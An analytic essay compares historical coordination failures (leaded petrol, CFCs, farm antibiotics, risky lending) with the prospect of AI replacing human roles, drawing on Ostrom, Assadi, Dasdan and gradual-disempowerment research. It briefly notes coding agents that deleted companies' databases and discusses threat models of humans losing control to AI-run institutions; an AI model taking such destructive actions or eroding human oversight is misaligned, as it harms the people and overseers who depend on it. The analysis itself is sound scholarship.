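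Most of the harm fell on outsiders, so most of these industries had no financial reason to want everyone to stop together. Swedish farmers nevertheless asked for a ban on growth promoters in 1984, and American CFC producers accepted a global limit in 1986. Both were under pressure from outside the industry, the farmers from critics and the CFC producers from the prospect of stricter rules at home.

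Six famous cases cannot show how often a warning is enough to stop a harm, because few people hear about it when a company drops a product after its staff object.

### Acknowledgement and voluntary pledges

Some companies stopped a harmful practice, or never started it, while their rivals continued. Wells Fargo refused to sell mortgages whose balance could grow, and Amoco sold lead-free premium petrol for decades. Facebook stopped rewarding angry reactions even though no law required it to.

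Denmark's chicken and pig farmers come closest to a whole industry that stopped on its own, since they gave up growth promoters years before the EU required it. But the Danish government had already banned one of the drugs, and the farmers' cooperatives made a joint decision easier. In 1988, DuPont announced its exit from CFCs nine days after a scientific panel blamed them for the ozone hole. But governments had already signed a treaty that would require its main rivals to cut production, although the treaty did not take effect until 1989.

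Companies mostly kept voluntary pledges only while doing so cost them little. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance closed after four and a half years, Tyson and Chick-fil-A relaxed their antibiotic standards, and McDonald's missed its deadline for setting targets on beef. The 26 drug makers that agreed to remove growth promotion from their labels did so, but their pledge differed from the others because the new labels legally bound farmers.

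Assadi describes a stronger kind of promise that the political scientist Jon Hovi and colleagues proposed for environmental treaties. Each country would deposit a large sum in advance and lose the money if it broke the agreement. Under this scheme, the banks that left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance would have forfeited their deposits. It is hard to persuade anyone to pay in, because those most likely to break the agreement have the most reason to refuse.

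### What came before the corrections

Action followed soon after some crises, but a crisis is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. The crash of 2008 led to new banking rules within two years, and the Montreal Protocol came two years after the discovery of the ozone hole. But when five workers died making the lead additive in 1924, sales stopped only for a time. The large American reductions in lead use came half a century later without a comparable disaster, mainly because lead ruined catalytic converters. The effect of a crisis can also fade, and governments have since postponed or loosened some of the bank rules that followed the crash.

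Cheap substitutes helped to reduce leaded petrol, CFC spray cans and, more recently, coal power. Yet by 2011 nearly half of American broiler chickens came from farms that used antibiotics only to treat disease, and the United States still took six more years to end the use of antibiotics to speed growth. Researchers disagree about whether substitutes for CFCs in refrigeration came before or after the treaty. Epstein, Pérez and colleagues (2014) write in *Governing the invisible commons* that DuPont's research had already produced substitutes, which gave the company a reason to want strict rules. Dugoua's patent counts suggest that much of the work followed the treaty. Both may be right if DuPont had promising chemicals in 1988 but still had to make them safe and usable.

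Having few producers makes a rule easier to enforce once a government has decided on it, as the FDA found with the 26 drug makers, but it also makes the decision harder to reach. Epstein and colleagues point out that, in theory, a small group with similar interests and a lot to lose should be good at organizing against regulation, while a large group of countries with different interests should be bad at organizing for it. That prediction contradicts the common explanation that the ozone treaty succeeded because only a few companies made CFCs, but it fits the case of leaded petrol, where one company and its owners held off restrictions for decades.

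Trade penalties played a large part only in the ozone case, although the EU's carbon border charge may come to play a similar one. The ozone treaty's members never had to use their penalties, so Epstein and colleagues suggest that penalties may matter less among countries than in villages. That does not follow, because a threat that works never has to be carried out, although there is also little evidence of an unused threat's effect.

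Legal liability has brought large changes only in social media, where Meta agreed to new limits for teenagers eight days into a trial. Ethyl sued the EPA to fight its limits. The SEC settled with Countrywide's Angelo Mozilo two years after the crash, too late to affect his company's lending.

A government with power over most of the competitors was more common than any of these conditions. The cases without one are Danish farmers, the investors who ended the boom in buyout loans, and the fall in the price of solar power, which spread to countries with no climate policy of their own.

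Public pressure also helped when campaigners were organized. Environmental groups had lobbied separately for years. Then groups from the United States, Europe and poorer countries met in London and agreed on one proposal for phasing out CFCs. According to Epstein and colleagues, they then persuaded hesitant governments to accept stricter limits and shorter deadlines. By Olson's reasoning, people who suffer a widely shared harm rarely organize this well.

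### Ostrom's conditions for managing shared resources

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that the users themselves had managed, some of them for centuries. Specific rules varied too much from place to place to explain which systems lasted, so she looked for more general features and published a list of eight in 1990:

- It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
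- The rules suit local conditions, and people's costs are in proportion to their benefits.
- Most people affected by the rules can help change them.
- Monitors who answer to the users check both the resource and people's behavior.
- Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious violations.
- People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- The government recognizes the users' right to organize.
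- Large systems consist of smaller ones in several layers.

Michael Cox and two colleagues later reviewed about 100 studies of such systems, and two-thirds supported the list. Whether it applies to the whole world is less certain. *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* argues that local and global problems have fundamentally the same logic. *Design Principles for Global Commons* finds that the list needs some changes to fit global resources or the risks of new technologies. In *Revisiting the Commons*, Ostrom, Burger and colleagues write that large resources that depend on international cooperation are among the hardest to manage.

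*Governing large-scale social-ecological systems* (Fleischman, Ban and colleagues, 2014) checked the list against five large cases: the ozone layer, the river Rhine, Australia's Great Barrier Reef, Indonesia's forests and Atlantic bluefin tuna. The ozone layer, the Rhine and the reef had strong monitoring of the resource, and they did best. It did not seem to matter whether the monitors answered to the users, as they do in a village. Evidence on penalties was mixed. The paper relies on existing accounts of only five cases, so it offers these findings as hypotheses to test.

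The most useful comparison is between factories and farms in the Rhine case. Large factories along the river report what they discharge and face penalties, whereas nobody monitors the farms. Factory pollution fell much more than runoff from fields. Runoff is also harder to trace and control, so monitoring may not account for the whole difference.

Similarly, Denmark and the Netherlands monitor antibiotic use on each farm and have greatly reduced it, while the United States does not monitor farms and has reduced it less.

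Ostrom's condition about fair costs helps explain why the ozone treaty bound more countries than the Kyoto Protocol did. Both treaties had weaker requirements for poorer countries. But the ozone treaty set limits for them and helped them pay to comply, whereas Kyoto set no limits for China or India, and the US Senate had already said it would not accept such an exemption.

Ostrom's villages can keep a rule-breaker off their pasture, but nobody can deny a country the protection of the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol's members instead threatened to exclude outsiders from trade in CFCs. Countries that leave the Paris Agreement lose nothing comparable.

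Ostrom thought people should act on climate without waiting for a global agreement. According to Ensia, an environmental magazine, her research led her to conclude that local and regional action is just as important, partly because it brings local benefits. Germany's subsidies for solar panels support this view, although most of their benefits went abroad.

### Assadi's three ways to halt unwanted competition

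Assadi discusses what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He names three conditions that could prevent it. A world government could ban unwanted practices that give an advantage. Without one, states might coordinate well enough to stop such practices. Or defense might be so much stronger than attack that a community could ignore its competitors and survive. Hunter-gatherers on remote islands had this protection until farmers could reach them by ship.

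Assadi cites the campaign against CFCs as a success for coordination between states, and it fits that description well. But it is a modest example, because the treaty restricted a small group of chemicals and left the rest of the economy as competitive as before. It also relied on national governments that could already force their own companies to obey.

The end of leaded petrol in the United States is closer to Assadi's first condition on a national scale, because one government had authority over every domestic refiner. Elsewhere, countries gave up leaded petrol one at a time, without a treaty requiring it. Countries that banned it early did not fall behind those that kept it, which resembles Assadi's third condition, with economic safety in place of military safety. Similarly, Danish pig farmers kept exporting without growth promoters.

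Coordination on more sensitive subjects would depend on inspections, and Assadi doubts that technology will necessarily make these easier. He describes a 2015 programming contest, set under an imaginary disarmament treaty, in which entrants wrote software that seemed to check whether an object was a nuclear weapon. The winning program could be made to accept an object with very little nuclear material, so a country could get credit for dismantling fake weapons. By contrast, scientists who suspected illegal CFC production could measure the air without using equipment that the suspects had helped design.

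Solar power does not fit any of the three conditions. Once it was cheap enough to compete, switching to it did not require a ban on coal, a treaty or protection from rivals.

This affects how Assadi estimates the danger. He multiplies three probabilities, each of which assumes that the conditions before it have failed:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage)

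Someone who put these at 90%, 60% and 50% would get a minimum of 27%. Assadi doesn't recommend particular numbers, and he notes that the product is a minimum only if an evolutionary future is inevitable without all three safeguards. If people can sometimes change what competition rewards, as they did with solar power, the true probability could be lower.

### Dasdan's Tragedy Index

In a December 2025 working paper he calls preliminary, Dasdan proposes a numerical Tragedy Index, meant to measure how hard it is to coordinate on a problem. He writes in the abstract that governing transformative AI, meaning systems near or above human intelligence, is orders of magnitude harder than dealing with climate change, nuclear weapons or bank runs.

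Dasdan rates each problem on five conditions. A low rating counts as 10, medium as 100, high as 1,000 and extreme as 10,000.

| Condition | Transformative AI | Climate change | Nuclear weapons | Bank runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many independent actors | High | High | Low | Extreme |
| Each actor's choice harms others | High | High | Extreme | High |
| Each does better by continuing, whatever others do | Extreme | Medium | High | High |
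| All would be better off if all stopped | Extreme | Extreme | Extreme | Medium |
| Agreements are hard to enforce | Extreme | High | High | High |
| Tragedy Index | 3,981 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The index is the fifth root of the five numbers multiplied together. For AI this gives

(10³ × 10³ × 10⁴ × 10⁴ × 10⁴)^(1/5) = 10^3.6 ≈ 3,981

AI therefore scores about four times as high as climate change, a difference of less than one order of magnitude. That ratio depends on multiplying by ten at each step, a choice Dasdan admits is somewhat arbitrary. If each step doubled the number instead, AI would score only about 1.5 times as high with the same ratings.

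The ratings are also matters of judgment. Lowering AI's three extreme ratings to high would reduce its score to 1,000, the same as for climate change. Dasdan gives roughly that score to today's competition between AI companies, but he still rates enforcement as extreme, so his formula gives 1,585. He justifies the enforcement rating by arguing that developers can hide training and copy software, but acknowledges elsewhere that the specialized hardware needed for advanced AI is easier to detect.

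Dasdan does not test whether higher scores go with longer delays or more failures, and his own examples raise doubts that they do. Bank runs score as high as climate change, yet he notes that deposit insurance solved the problem for insured deposits. A single national government could provide that insurance, even with millions of depositors. Bank runs also do not meet his third condition, because a depositor who is sure that everyone else will stay has no reason to withdraw.

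The index also has a problem with harm to outsiders. Dasdan gives a score of zero, which he labels "solved", to any problem that lacks one of the five conditions. Sneeringer and colleagues estimate that farms that used growth promoters would have lost money even if every farm had stopped. If Dasdan had scored only those farms, the fourth condition would have been absent and the index zero. The practice still lasted for decades, partly because farmers had no financial reason to want it to end.

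Dasdan's comparison with weapons treaties is more informative than the score. Inspectors can look for uranium enrichment plants, and nuclear power stations use a different grade of fuel from bombs. The same AI model, however, can serve both a company and an army. Countries can also give up chemical weapons and still fight with conventional ones, but he sees no substitute for AI. These differences are reasons to expect AI agreements to be harder to reach and enforce, though they don't show how much harder.

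Dasdan also names results that would prove him wrong, such as a verifiable voluntary pause in AI development that lasted at least 12 months and included the major developers. Anthropic planned its delay to last at least six weeks, and by early December 2026 no rival had said it would join.

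## What the cases predict for human roles

The six older cases suggest what to expect as AI takes over work and decisions that people now handle. Six cases is a small sample, so predictions based on them are worth making only if events could prove them wrong.

| Prediction | Basis | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Employers' warnings will not slow replacement | All six practices continued on a large scale after a company or official body acknowledged the harm | By 2030, companies that warned about AI replacing people have kept more staff than similar companies that did not |
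| Pledges to keep people in charge will weaken when rivals do not match them | Banks' net-zero pledges, chicken companies' antibiotic standards, Anthropic's promise to pause | Most pledges made by the end of 2026 stand unchanged in 2031, although the main rivals never made them |
| Binding rules will come first where people can see a harm and trace it to someone | Factories along the Rhine, which face stricter control than farms | A large economy limits how many decisions its companies or ministries may hand to AI before it restricts AI in hiring or layoffs |
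| Governments will later loosen some of the rules | Bank capital rules and the guidance on buyout loans | Ten years after adopting such rules, no large economy has postponed or weakened one |
| Companies with thin profit margins will replace people faster than companies with wide ones | Shleifer's account of child labor, though Meta had wide margins and still kept harmful features | Payroll records show no difference between the two for the same kind of work |

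The prediction about pledges has the best support, since companies in banking, farming and AI have all relaxed pledges that their rivals had not made. It applies only to pledges that put a company at a disadvantage. A company loses little, for example, by pledging that a person will read every complaint about its software.

The test of the prediction about warnings is whether companies that give warnings behave differently from similar companies that do not. A general slowdown in replacement would not refute the prediction, because the cause could be that AI does the work badly.

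In March 2025, New York became the first US state to ask employers who file notice of a mass layoff whether AI played a part, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026). This is an early sign that rules come first where a harm is easy to see and to trace, since a mass layoff is visible and everyone knows which employer ordered it. The ozone treaty counts against this prediction, because nobody could see the ozone layer thinning without instruments, and governments signed before scientists had firmly blamed CFCs.

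Most of these predictions could come true even if employers faced no competition and just did not care. Only the prediction about profit margins tests whether competition is the cause. If a software company that keeps 40% of its revenue as profit replaces its support staff as fast as a retailer that keeps 3%, competition is probably not the main cause.

### Differences that could make correction harder

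People harmed by leaded petrol could still vote, strike and pay taxes. People replaced by AI may have less power to demand a correction, so governments might adopt rules later than in the older cases and loosen them sooner. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) therefore argues that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive to do so. It cites oil states as evidence and wrongly claims that most Saudis and Omanis live in abject poverty, but its point about timing does not depend on that claim.

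*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, takes the opposite view, that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Pensioners are evidence for this view, because politicians compete for their votes even though they do little paid work. But workers' taxes pay for most public pensions, and every democracy so far has needed most people's work.

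The gains from using AI are also larger than in most of the older cases. If wages make up 60% of a company's costs, and AI can do a quarter of the work at half the price, using it cuts the company's total costs by 7.5%. Growth promoters raised a farm's productivity by an estimated 1–3%, and CFCs brought in about 2% of DuPont's revenue. Pledges to keep people in charge are therefore likely to break sooner than farmers' or chemical companies' pledges did.

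Competition between countries makes governments more likely to loosen their rules. Office work can move abroad in seconds, and customs officers can weigh imported cement but cannot tell whether a person or an AI wrote an imported report. Governments may also fear falling behind militarily. Still, studies of carbon prices found that less business moved abroad than industry had feared, so a government's claim that it must loosen a rule to stay competitive needs evidence.

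Change may also come too fast for the usual political response. After officials recognized the harm, binding rules took four years for banks and 11 for the ozone treaty. AI agents became far better at freelance projects in 13 months. Employment has changed much more slowly, but *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) suggests that the slow pace may not last. In one version of its theoretical model, firms gradually reduce their share of human workers as AI improves. In another, the whole industry switches to AI-run production once it becomes cheaper than production by firms that employ people. Unemployment might therefore rise gradually and then jump. Rules written during the gradual stage could be too weak for the jump, and new ones would come late.

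### Differences that could make it easier

People who lose their jobs know it, whereas a patient with a resistant infection usually cannot tell whether it began on a farm. Workers also vote, so elections could slow replacement even if employers' warnings do not. Both facts make early rules on layoffs more likely. They do less to encourage rules on hiring, because nobody knows who would have got a job that an employer never advertised.

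*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control over decisions may shrink so subtly that nobody notices until people have given up their authority. The paper suggests tracking control over long periods to catch the decline earlier.

Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so governments could limit the supply for training new models by regulating those companies, much as the FDA changed farming through a few drug makers. That could slow change and make an agreement between countries easier to check, which would reduce the pressure to loosen it. But regulators cannot tell from chip counts whether a model already on sale helps a clerk or replaces one.

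AI could also help the institutions that respond. A labor inspector might use it to search a company's records for decisions that no person reviewed, which would make a hidden harm traceable and bring rules sooner. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that argue for people's interests and can keep up with automated competitors. But in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit doubts that future AI will solve the problem by itself. He argues that a powerful company or government will probably have built the most capable systems, so those systems are unlikely to represent each person faithfully. That is a reason to expect AI to help some people more than others, though for now a union can buy many of the same models as an employer.

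### Technologies that societies held back

The older cases probably exaggerate how long known harms last, because they are famous for lasting. Suppose companies recognize 100 harms and end 80 of them within two years. Someone who studies only the other 20 will conclude that recognizing a harm never leads companies to end it.

The research group AI Impacts looked for cases at the other extreme, in which people had a strong incentive to use a technology but held back because of its dangers to others or ethical concerns. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from three:

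- Geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a thousandth of the cost. Opposition from scientists and campaigners has prevented most of the research it would require.
- Italy banned nuclear power, and safety rules in the United States made plants about ten times as expensive to build.
- In human challenge trials, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have made COVID-19 vaccines available more than a month earlier, but nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines in the usual way.

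These cases show that rules and social norms can outweigh very large benefits. Restraint can also do harm, and AI Impacts estimates that earlier vaccines would have saved many thousands of lives.

Part of the explanation is how people judge regulators. The public blames an official who approves something that goes wrong, but rarely one who refuses something useful. Most employers can replace a person with AI without anyone's approval. This suggests that replacement will be slower in medicine and other work that requires a license than in unlicensed work that AI can do equally well. Researchers could test this prediction with payroll records.

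AI Impacts is mainly unsure whether anyone in its own cases was strongly tempted. Society would have gained a great deal from faster vaccines, but a drug company might not have earned much more by selling them a month sooner. An employer who replaces a worker, however, keeps the saving, so the three cases are a weaker guide to replacement than they seem from the sums involved. AI Impacts also doubts that scientists could make AI research taboo, as they did with geoengineering, because so many people have already built careers in AI research.

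AI Impacts looked for cases of restraint, and the older cases were chosen because the harm continued, so neither collection shows how often companies or governments act on a warning. Whether a case counts as restraint can also depend on the starting date. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, by AI Impacts, lists CFCs from 1985 onward as a plausible but uninvestigated example of restraint. Counted from 1976, when the danger was officially recognized, the same case shows 11 years of delay. A fairer test would take every chemical that a regulator judged dangerous in a given year and track what happened to each.

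This problem weakens the prediction about warnings most, because the missing cases are those where a warning was enough to stop the harm. It hardly affects the prediction about profit margins, which compares companies with one another.

### Whether the loss of human roles is a recognized harm

Job loss is at least partly a recognized harm, since some AI developers have warned about it. People's loss of influence over decisions barely counts as a recognized harm yet, because most large companies do not mention it in public.

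Experts are more worried than companies. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 of them to rate 24 risks over the next five years. The experts gave both "inequality and unemployment" and "concentration of power" a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. But a loss of $100 billion, about 0.3% of what the US economy produces in a year, was enough to count as a catastrophe, so these estimates do not show that the experts expected people to lose control of their societies. The experts also judged the public and AI users to be the most exposed and developers and governments the most responsible, so, as with most of the older harms, those best able to prevent the damage would not bear most of it.

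Many people welcome parts of the change. Someone who lets software fill in a tax form may be glad to be rid of the chore. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, argues that deferring to AI is not in itself disempowering or a problem. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, notes that some versions of disempowerment could look like a utopia, with people flourishing in a society that benevolent AI manages.

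Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer but their share of influence shrinks. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever but remain marginal in the countries around them. They still consider this outcome an enormous loss, because people could no longer direct the economy toward what they want. Others might accept it in return for comfort and good health.

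*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a way to distinguish welcome delegation from a lasting loss of control. It notes that people can have meaningful control without supervising every action, and it separates how much influence they have now from how likely they are to keep or regain it. A city that lets software run its traffic lights can go back to manual control, but a government may be unable to take back its tax office once everyone who knew how to run it has left.

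By this standard, the harm to watch for is people being unable to take back a decision when they want to. Australia could still take back its welfare debt decisions. If officials recognize such a loss only after it has happened, leaded petrol is the best guide among the older cases, because recognizing the harm alone took half a century.

### Protest, conflict and reversal

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse. Hardly anyone in them fights back. Jedlička thinks people would resist long before they had lost everything.

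English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm laborers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Jedlička says the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. But historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, whom he cites, concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale after the Swing Riots. Many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled, so they may organize better than farm laborers could. Hollywood writers have already won limits on AI by striking.

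People also act on what they believe, whether or not it is true. A sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. Similarly, Jedlička argues that whom the public blames for a layoff matters more than whether AI caused it. Employers who use AI as an excuse for ordinary cuts may therefore provoke a backlash against AI that its actual effects would not have caused.

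Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which expectations of a breakthrough in AI become strong enough to change how AI develops, before the breakthrough happens. A widely believed forecast of disempowerment could then prevent the outcome it describes. He also doubts that the outcome would be the same everywhere, because the European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and China's ruling party tightly controls its economy.

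This criticism also applies to the predictions above. None of them concerns protest, though several of the older harms ended partly because people outside the industry objected. If Jedlička is right, strikes over AI should spread well beyond the creative industries, and countries with similar economies should adopt very different rules.

Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt, but argue that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it put any pressure on the government. Jedlička thinks they treat conflict too briefly, but concedes that a government can crush an uprising and delay change for decades. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that people who hand over decisions lose the ability to make them and eventually to contest them.

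These replies work poorly against early protest, because people still staff police forces and armies, and strikers can still stop production. Much depends on whether a backlash comes before governments and employers can manage without people. Job losses may well provoke one early enough, since office work looks easier to automate than soldiers' work.

In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit gives a more general reply to critics who trust one institution to repair another. He argues that as people are needed less, the economy, the state and culture all weaken as safeguards at the same time. Suppose each of the three has a 30% chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If a single cause makes them fail together, the chance is 30%.

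This is a good reason not to treat the three as separate safeguards, but it does not show that any of them will fail. They may also weaken at different speeds, in which case the strongest could still help repair the others.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change society profoundly but slowly, as electricity did. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that AI does good or harm when people use it, not when developers build it. Employers, professions and governments therefore have many chances to shape the result. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment places them among "the patient", who think it will be more than ten years before AI can do many work tasks reliably. AI's recent scores on freelance projects make that estimate look too long, but their main argument is about how organizations change,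 so it would hold even if AI improved quickly.

Narayanan and Kapoor use the example of software engineering, which they divide into deciding what to build, writing the code, and checking and answering for the result. AI has taken over much of the coding. They cite a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more software releases. In their view, engineers still have to decide what to build and check the result, and better AI alone will not change that.

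Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt most stories about layoffs caused by AI. In a survey they cite of more than 1,000 executives, 21% had made large job cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2% had done so because of AI they were already using. By late May 2026, only one company, Nespresso, had told New York that AI played a part in a mass layoff, and it accounted for 46 of about 25,000 affected workers. That figure depends on employers' honesty. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that AI reduces employment mainly through slower hiring, which layoff notices don't record.

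SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, also found little sign of harm. Companies that adopted AI increased their employment by 10% over the next two years, though companies that were already growing may have been more likely to adopt it.

Slow change can still add up. Federal Reserve economists cited by Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that employment of software engineers has grown about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. After ten years at that rate, there would be about a quarter fewer engineers than otherwise. Ten years is long enough to retrain people and write new laws, but governments may not use the time. The United States took 48 years after the British warning to stop farmers from using medically important antibiotics to make animals grow faster.

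Narayanan and Kapoor expect law, liability and professional norms to keep people accountable even if AI becomes able to work alone. They regard the incidents in which coding agents deleted companies' databases as rare cases of carelessness. Mortgage lenders before 2008 competed by dropping routine checks, but they soon sold their loans and left the losses to others. A company that sells faulty software has to answer to its own customers, so it has more reason to keep checking.

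Kulveit, in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, objects to economists' usual assumption that a technology will change some quantities but leave the structure of the economy much the same. He grants that the assumption mostly worked for earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people will move on to harder decisions as AI takes over the easier ones. That holds only as long as people make some of the harder decisions better than AI.

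Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself, which they thought was a long way off. METR's estimates since then suggest that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic. People still direct that work, so this is only part of what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, but it has come sooner than they expected. Their claim that hospitals and ministries will reorganize slowly could still be right, because faster AI research does not remove the legal and practical obstacles there.

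The two sides want similar measurements. Narayanan and Kapoor say one of the most critical gaps in the data is how often people use AI for high-stakes tasks without proper supervision. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how much money AI systems spend unsupervised, how complex laws become and how much popular content people still create. The hardest test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view will come in industries with thin margins, where a company that stops checking its AI's decisions can undercut competitors that still check.
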